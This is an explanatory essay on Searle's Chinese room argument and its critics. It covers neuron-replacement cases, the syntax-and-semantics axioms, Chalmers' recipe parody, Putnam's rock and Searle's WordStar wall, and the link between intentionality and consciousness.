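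One reason to doubt that the room can run every program is that a machine can imitate another's answers without using its method. A program can play some chess endings, for example, either by looking up moves in a table or by searching for them. This hardly matters if the man's program only has to pass the Turing test, since any program that gives suitable answers will do. But if he has to reproduce the brain's inner workings, one computer's ability to imitate another's outputs doesn't guarantee that he can. Without the test, it is therefore harder for Searle to show that the man is running the right program.

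### One nerve cell at a time

In 1991, Jerry Fodor required that symbols cause their effects directly, with no man in between. By that requirement, the man would not count as running the brain's program either. Fodor concluded that the room was irrelevant to the claim that anything sufficiently equivalent to a Chinese speaker's brain can speak Chinese.

Fodor's requirement makes more sense for a copy of a brain than for a rulebook, because nerve cells act on one another directly. But Searle could satisfy it by removing the man from the waterworks and letting the flow in one pipe open the valve in the next. Most people would be just as reluctant to say the pipes understood Chinese.

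The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Searle operates a single artificial nerve cell in a patient's brain. One of the patient's own nerve cells has failed, and surgeons have installed the tiny artificial one beside it. When the neighbouring cells stimulate it, a light goes on in Searle's room. Searle looks up what to do and works some valves and switches, and a radio signal makes the artificial cell release the chemicals the natural one would have released. Neither he nor the patient knows about the arrangement. If the patient is a Chinese speaker, she speaks Chinese exactly as before.

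It would be very odd to say that she had stopped understanding it, because she has lost only one cell in 100 billion and its replacement does the same job. But if Fodor's requirement is right, her brain no longer runs its old program, since there is now a man between two of its cells. Fodor could say that one exception makes no difference, but he would then have to explain how many exceptions would.

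Suppose her disease spreads and Searle takes over cell after cell until he is operating all of them. He would have to be superhuman, because even if each cell needed attention only once a second, he would have to perform 100 billion actions a second. The artificial cells still affect one another as the natural ones did, so her speech doesn't change. Searle still understands no Chinese. Either she understands it to the end, even though a man who doesn't is operating every cell in her brain, or her understanding disappears along the way.

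Zenon Pylyshyn described the second outcome in 1980, using computer chips in place of the man. As more chips replaced your cells, he wrote, you would probably keep speaking just as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". If the loss were sudden, replacing a single cell would end her understanding of Chinese. If it were gradual, she would understand less and less while still saying, in fluent Chinese, that she had noticed no change.

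A gradual loss is possible even without a clear boundary, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time without any single hair making the difference. It is harder to explain why the patient never complains. Pain or confusion would normally change what she said, but here every cell that controls her speech behaves as it always did, so she couldn't tell anyone if her understanding were fading.

When the man in the room says he understands no Chinese, Searle relies on his word, so Searle needs a reason to reject the patient's word when she says she does. He can answer that nobody doubts the man has a mind, whereas her case is meant to settle whether she still has one. That answer is reasonable once Searle has replaced every cell. But after the first operation nobody doubts that she has a mind either, and he can't say at what point between the first operation and the last we should stop believing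 her.

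## Versions without a room

The waterworks, the gym and the patient with artificial nerve cells are all strange imaginary cases, and readers disagree about whether anything in them understands. Searle also had an argument from general premises, none of which mentions a room, a conversation or a test. He gave it in a 1984 book, *Minds, Brains and Science*, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave it priority from then on, although most people kept discussing the story.

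### Three premises

In his 1990 *Scientific American* article, Searle called the premises "axioms". Slightly reworded, the argument runs:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

Syntax would be constitutive of semantics if having a meaning were nothing more than having the right syntax, and sufficient for semantics if everything with the right syntax had a meaning.

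Searle illustrates line 1 with an example from Turing's early theory of computers, in which a rule might tell the machine to write a 0, move one square left on its tape and then erase a 1. Such a rule doesn't specify what the 0 stands for, so a programmer could use it to calculate wages or play chess. It also doesn't specify what the tape is made of. Searle means line 2 as a reminder of something obvious. When he thinks about the last presidential election, certain words go through his mind, and they are about the election because he knows what they mean.

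The conclusion follows only if line 1 means that programs are purely formal, with no meaning of their own. Georges Rey objected in 2002 that this doesn't follow from how people specify programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the symbols in a computation can have meanings, and usually do, even though the rules for handling them never mention those meanings. Similarly, a printer can set the word "hamburger" from a list of nine letters that doesn't mention food, but the word still means a kind of food.

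Searle would answer that the printed word has meaning only because people give it meaning, and that the same is true of symbols in a computer. Whether he is right about the computer depends on line 3.

### What supports the third premise

Searle introduced line 3 as the point the Chinese room had demonstrated, then added that it was, at one level, true by definition. Later in the article he called it a logical truth and said this was why he had spent so little time arguing for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the room as the support for line 3. But a logical truth doesn't need a story to support it, so either the room is unnecessary or line 3 isn't a logical truth.

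In one sense, line 3 is true by definition. A logician who invents an artificial language begins by listing its symbols and the rules for handling them. One rule might allow anyone who has written "P" and "if P then Q" to write "Q". The logician decides what P and Q stand for only afterwards. The rule works equally well whether they are about rain or share prices, so someone can know the rules without knowing what the symbols mean.

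Supporters of strong AI can accept all this and still claim that a system comes to have mental contents by carrying out the right operations. The definitions of "syntax" and "semantics" can't settle that claim, because it is about what happens when something runs a program. Shaffer therefore accuses Searle of begging the question by asserting line 3 as a logical truth.

Searle did argue for the stronger claim without relying on the man's ignorance. He supposed that undetectable Chinese thinking really was going on in the room, and asked what made it Chinese. The bored man could treat the symbols as chess moves, and a woman looking in through the window could read them as stock market predictions. Searle asked which of these meanings the system was "giving off". Since there is no limit to the possible readings, he concluded that the symbols have no meaning of their own. The same argument would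 work for a computer in an empty building.

However, with a suitable code, the woman at the window could also read the firing of Searle's nerve cells as predictions about the stock market, and he would still be thinking about the election. So even if an onlooker can assign other meanings to a system's states, those states may still have meanings of their own. Searle could reply that his brain has causal powers as well as a pattern of activity, and that these powers determine what he is thinking about. But he would then need to show that a computer running the right program lacks such powers, and he can't do that just by pointing out that the woman can read the symbols as she likes.

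Searle therefore still needs the room to support the stronger claim. The man has all the syntax that any program could supply, and he gets no meaning from it. This is good evidence that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the support for line 3 now depends partly on inferring that the system doesn't understand it either. Anyone who thinks that the system, or a virtual mind, understands Chinese will reject line 3 for the same reason they rejected the original argument.

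The syntax argument doesn't need the Turing test. For the man to support line 3, he must follow formal rules, but his answers don't have to fool anybody.

### Recipes and cakes

A common objection is that a computer running a program is more than syntax. Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, even simple addition. *Computational Implementation* (2016) draws the same distinction more generally, between a computational model, which is an abstract entity that has no location in space or time and takes no part in causal interactions, and a computer or a brain, which is a physical thing that may implement the model. Line 1 of Searle's argument is true of the abstract program, but strong AI is a theory about machines that run programs.

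In 1996 David Chalmers made the point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

A cook who follows a recipe can get a crumbly cake even though the recipe itself isn't crumbly. The mistake in the parody is to infer what following a recipe can produce from what the recipe itself is like. Searle makes the same mistake if he infers from the formal character of programs that running one can't produce a mind.

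Searle had already answered a version of this objection when he replied to the Churchlands. His answer was that the hardware has causal powers, but strong AI treats it as irrelevant. The cake's crumbliness, for example, comes from flour and butter, and a cook who carried out every step with wet clay wouldn't produce a cake. Supporters of strong AI think a mind is different, because they say anything that can run the program will do.

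Chalmers agrees that minds differ from cakes in this way. He calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it depends only on how a system's parts work together, not on what they are made of. Being a game of chess is probably such a property, since a bottle top can serve as a knight, but crumbliness is not. Chalmers thinks that having a mind is also an organizational invariant, so a simulated mind, unlike a simulated cake, could be the real thing. The parody doesn't support this claim, and he argues for it separately by imagining the gradual replacement of nerve cells. But the parody does show that the three premises, as they stand, don't rule the claim out.

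In his address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle went further and denied that an implemented program has any causal powers beyond those of the medium that implements it. He admitted that this left a puzzle, since computer users often explain the result of pressing a key by saying which text editor the machine was running, and this sounds like an ordinary causal explanation. He answered that such explanations refer indirectly to the people who programmed the machine. He compared them to saying that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* and not a novel by Dostoevsky.

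This isn't quite enough, because installing a program changes a computer physically. A computer that couldn't play chess can do so once a chess program is installed, because its circuits now respond differently to the same key. Dennett described programming as reorganizing how each change in an object's state depends on the state before. On Searle's view, he wrote, such reorganization could never give an object a mind if the object didn't already have the power to cause one. Dennett thought reorganization was exactly what could give an object a mind, although he thought the right sort of program was unlikely to run on anything except an organic brain.

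Searle can agree that the chess program gives the machine new abilities and still deny that understanding is among them. Neither Dennett's general point nor the parody shows that he is wrong. Margaret Boden went further, arguing that a program's symbols give it "a toehold in semantics" because they make the machine do things, and part of what an instruction means is what it causes. This is a plausible account of the instruction to erase a 1, but it is harder to see how it would apply to the word "hamburger" in a computer that has no camera. Boden thought a robot might have the causal powers to refer to a hamburger.

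Nothing inside a computer reads the symbols as the man in the room does, either. Voltages change and cause other voltages to change, and people find it useful to call some of them 0s and 1s. The encyclopedia compares this to a toaster. If a light square of bread counts as 0 and a dark one as 1, a toaster rewrites 0s as 1s, but nobody wonders how rewriting symbols produces toast. Critics who argue this way conclude that a machine would have to get meaning from causes, and that Searle's premise about syntax is irrelevant.

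### Understanding as a kind of syntax

William Rapaport instead rejects line 3. He has long argued that understanding is a special kind of syntactic structure, in which symbols such as Chinese words are linked to concepts that are also stored as symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this family of views with the example of a kiwi. A computer state might represent a kiwi because it is linked to the states for "bird" and "flightless". The state for "flightless" might get its content from a link between "not" and "able to fly", and so on through a large network.

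Results in logic make the idea more attractive. From "all birds have feathers" and "a kiwi is a bird", a machine can derive "a kiwi has feathers" by a rule that refers only to the shapes of sentences. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, so in this case the formal relations between sentences match the relations between their meanings. According to Searle, the hope behind much of cognitive science is that if researchers get the formal rules right, the semantics will follow.

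But the rule about birds would work just as well if "bird" meant ship and "feathers" meant sails. Adding links leaves fewer readings that fit, but it doesn't obviously connect any of the words to birds. Harnad's all-Chinese dictionary has the same problem. In 2006 Rapaport compared the man in the room with Helen Keller, who learned language after losing her sight and hearing as a small child. J. Ford replied in the title of a 2011 paper that Keller was never in a Chinese room. She could at least feel, taste and smell the things whose names she was learning.

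Searle's most direct answer to Rapaport is that the man could follow every link in the network and still not know what a kiwi is. Rapaport could reply that the understanding belongs to the network, not to the man. Deciding between them requires settling the dispute over the systems reply. Calling line 3 a logical truth doesn't help, because Rapaport has a theory on which it is false.

### A wall that runs WordStar

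Until about 1990, Searle assumed that it is an objective fact which program a machine is running. In the same address he gave this up and argued that something is a computer only relative to an observer. He was arguing against the claim that the brain is a digital computer, which someone could believe without believing that a program is all there is to a mind.

Writers on computation often say that a computer could be made of almost anything. Ned Block had described switches worked by cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn had described a group of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine. Searle thought this should worry them. He argued that a carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of just any material, because it has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. Someone could treat the states of any object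 that way.

Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any program that a brain runs.

If this is right, strong AI implies that the wall understands Chinese, which is absurd enough to count against the theory even without the Chinese room. But Searle's main conclusion was that scientists could never discover that brains compute, the way they discovered that hearts pump blood, because people assign computation to physical systems. He compared computation to being a chair. Explorers might find chair-shaped rocks, but a rock functions as a chair only for people who use it or regard it as one.

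The biologist John Maynard Smith disagreed in an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. He said that a computer can simulate anything that obeys physical laws, within limits of accuracy and speed, but that this doesn't make everything a computer, since nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate the weather.

### A rock with two states

Hilary Putnam had given a more detailed argument of this kind in 1988. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, set out Putnam's reasoning and explained what he thought was wrong with it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it produces the sequence ABABABA.

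Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock's surroundings keep changing its exact physical condition, which never repeats. Let s1 be the set of all the conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
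| Label | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Putnam defines A as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and B as being in s2, s4 or s6. With these definitions, the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the automaton. The method works for any automaton of this type and any length of time, so every rock seems to implement all such automata.

Chalmers replied that the rock matches only a "trace", the sequence of states on one particular run. The rock implements the automaton only if it would go to B whenever it was in A. If someone had kicked it at 12:03, it might have entered a condition outside all seven sets, and so been in neither A nor B. Many automata also have rules for states they don't reach on a given run, such as a rule that leads from C to D, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that rule.

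A lamp with a push switch shows what the rock lacks. Pressing the switch turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. If someone presses the switch once a minute, the lamp alternates just as the automaton does. But if nobody had pressed the switch at 12:03, the lamp would have stayed as it was until the next press. This statement about what would have happened is called a counterfactual, and it is true of the lamp whatever anyone calls its states.

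According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block gave the same kind of answer to Searle's wall in 2002. John Haugeland added that real symbols require reliable ways of writing and reading them, so an accidental pattern among molecules doesn't count. Someone using WordStar who types a "k" gets a "k", and would have got a "j" if she had typed that instead, but nobody can type anything on the wall.

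Counterfactuals rule out less than one might expect, though, when an automaton takes no input. Chalmers showed that a rock would pass the test for every such automaton if it contained a reliable clock and a "dial", meaning any part that stays where it is set. One can then label combinations of clock time and dial position so that all the required counterfactuals are true. He therefore linked his account of implementation to a different class of automata, which he argued places a very strong constraint on the physical system.

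Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gave up Putnam's claim that everything implements every automaton and defended the weaker claim that everything implements the trace of an automaton over a limited time. Even this weaker claim is awkward for anyone who thinks that computation produces experience. Imagine two machines that go through the same states for an hour, although one has a faulty part that would have jammed if its input had been different. It seems reasonable to say that only the machine without the fault was running the whole program, but odd to say that only that machine felt anything.

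Oron Shagrir raises the further difficulty that a single system may implement several automata at once. If the right automaton were enough for a mind, the system might have several minds. This resembles Cole's speakers of Chinese and Korean, except that these minds could depend on exactly the same physical events.

These problems are much smaller than the one Searle began with. He thought it was probably possible to tighten the definition of computation so that walls didn't count, but he said this wouldn't help, because physics doesn't define symbols, and so calling a physical state a symbol would still depend on an observer. As Rey objected, symbols aren't observer-relative just because physics doesn't define them. Physics doesn't define predators either, but foxes hunted rabbits before anyone was there to describe it. Shaffer likewise says that what matters about syntax is structure, and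 that structures are as real as anything else. The lamp, for example, would alternate in the same lawful way whether or not anyone knew what lamps were for.

### Whether this is still the Chinese room argument

In the address, Searle called the point about observers "a different argument from the Chinese Room Argument" and said he should have seen it ten years earlier. In The New York Review of Books he also called it a natural extension of the older argument, which showed that semantics isn't intrinsic to syntax. He was now claiming that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics.

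The first description is better because the two arguments have different conclusions. The conclusion of the Chinese room argument is that running a program is not enough for a mind. But if running a program depends on an observer, the claim that the brain is a computer has no clear sense, and Searle said he now had trouble stating that claim in a testable form.

The new argument also changes the status of the man in the room. Searle said that a human computer really follows a program because he consciously goes through the steps, while an electronic computer only behaves as if it were following rules. Hayes had said nearly the opposite, that the electronic computer runs the program and the man merely simulates a run of it. If Searle is right, the machine's program depends on an outside observer but the man's doesn't. The two are then less alike than they seemed in the original argument, so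 it is harder to draw conclusions about the machine from the man's case.

A supporter of the Chinese room can leave the new argument out. If the reply about counterfactuals succeeds, there is a fact about which program a machine is running, as Searle originally assumed, and he can still ask whether running it is enough for understanding.

### From understanding to consciousness

By 2010 Searle was saying the room had shown that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The original 1980 paper was about intentionality and understanding, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its argument doesn't directly support extending the conclusion to consciousness. Chalmers had suggested in 1996 that consciousness was the real issue, since Searle's later writings treat it as necessary for intentionality.

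The link between the two comes from Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality. Some early critics pointed out that the symbols in the room are Chinese writing, so they mean something whether or not the man knows it. Searle agreed, but said that writing has only derived intentionality, which it gets from the people who read and write it. A thought about a hamburger has original intentionality and doesn't need a reader. He held that only states that are at least potentially conscious can have original intentionality. A sleeping person can still believe that hamburgers contain beef, because the belief could become conscious.

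In 2013 Terry Horgan argued that the main lesson of the Chinese Room is that original intentionality requires states with "intrinsic phenomenal character", meaning there is something it is like to be in them. On his view, the man in the room handles Chinese without the experience of understanding it, so nothing he writes is about anything for him.

If understanding is an experience, the man is unlikely to be wrong about whether he is having it. This weakens Larry Hauser's objection that Searle moved too quickly from "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing" to the conclusion that he understood nothing. But the man's report is still evidence only about his own understanding.

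Behaviour matters much less in this version. Searle remarked in 1990 that he could easily program his computer to print "I love you, Suzy", and that nobody should take this as a sign of love. In a letter to The New York Review of Books that year, he gave an example with no output. He described cocaine as working partly by stopping certain receptors from reabsorbing norepinephrine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Suppose someone arranges beer cans to match the pattern of the synapses and bombards them with ping-pong balls to match the activity of the norepinephrine. Searle said no neurobiologist would seriously believe that the cans must be feeling a cocaine high.

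The beer-can example has no rulebook, judge or man to consult. Like Block's nation of China, it depends entirely on the reader's sense that such a thing couldn't feel anything, which someone who thinks experience depends on organization won't share. The encyclopedia suggests that brain research may eventually help. It cites a 2012 review of anaesthesia research, which reports that people lose consciousness when information flow between areas of the cortex breaks down. Functionalism will gain support if consciousness turns out to depend on information flow at this fairly abstract level, and Searle's view will if it depends on the chemistry of the cells.

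### Meaning and awareness of meaning

Dennett thought that Searle had confused the question of whether a system's states can get their meaning from syntax with the question of whether the system can become conscious of that meaning. The man in the room isn't conscious of what the Chinese symbols mean, but it doesn't follow that they have no meaning in the system he is part of.

The encyclopedia gives the example of a photograph of Turing, which is a picture of Turing even if someone mistakes it for a picture of somebody else. Similarly, if a robot produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" because of where it is, the sentence is arguably about that robot and that room, whatever a listener thinks. On this view, interpreting a sentence is a further act, and a listener can get it wrong only because the sentence was already about something.

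Searle can reply that a photograph has this kind of meaning too, yet no one thinks it understands who is in it, and his question was always about understanding. This is a reasonable defence of the original argument, but it causes trouble for the syntax argument, because line 3 is about semantics in general. If the robot's sentence is about the clock-room without anyone being aware of it, then semantics doesn't require awareness, and the man's lack of awareness doesn't show that semantics is missing. Searle could restrict line 3 to conscious meaning, but critics who think that people understand a good deal unconsciously would then have less reason to accept that running a program can't produce understanding.

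One can also doubt that computers mean anything without appealing to consciousness. Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, and that people do the adding with them. But he thought this was because genuine content depends on a history of natural selection or learning. On his view, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a living person, the copy would at first have no beliefs, although it would talk as if it did. His theory seems to allow a machine to acquire beliefs by learning, whether or not it was conscious.

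Dennett himself holds the more radical view that all intentionality, including our own, is derived, and that we attribute beliefs to people and machines alike because doing so helps us predict them. Few of Searle's critics need more than the weaker claim that having a meaning is different from being aware of it.

### What evolution could select

If zombies are possible, it is hard to see how evolution could have favoured creatures that understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for Searle's own examples, since he allowed that even a system of water pipes could match any human behaviour and understand nothing. A creature that understood where to find water would then have no advantage over one that processed the same information and walked to the same pool without understanding.

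Maynard Smith raised a related question in his exchange with Searle, asking how some organisms came to be conscious when once none were. Searle had denied that consciousness depends on being made of nerve cells and criticized the view that it depends on how the parts are arranged, so Maynard Smith asked what else it could depend on. Searle answered that it depends on the causal powers of the brain, but he couldn't say which ones mattered.

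The objection about selection wrongly assumes that understanding is useless if something else could have done the same job. An electric pump could circulate blood as well as a heart does, but hearts still evolved because they pump blood. Selection depends on how an organism fares against its actual rivals, and our ancestors were not competing with creatures that ran programs for faking understanding. If our ancestors' brains relied on conscious understanding to find water and avoid predators, selection could have favoured it even though some other mechanism would have worked.

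This defence requires consciousness to have effects, as a heart does. Searle thought it does. He considered consciousness a higher-level physical feature of the brain, much as solidity is a feature of a table, so he saw no special puzzle about how it can have effects. Maynard Smith was doubtful. When he puts his hand in a flame, events in his brain cause him both to feel pain and to pull his hand away. He saw no need for the pain to be a further cause. If he is right, pain may have evolved only because it accompanies useful brain events, as the redness of blood accompanies its ability to carry oxygen.

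The objection doesn't refute Searle, because he can accept either account of how conscious creatures evolved. On both accounts, however, two creatures could behave identically while only one understood. If he also ties understanding to consciousness, he can't tell from behaviour alone which one understands. He would have to know which physical processes cause consciousness, and he admitted that science had barely begun to find this out.
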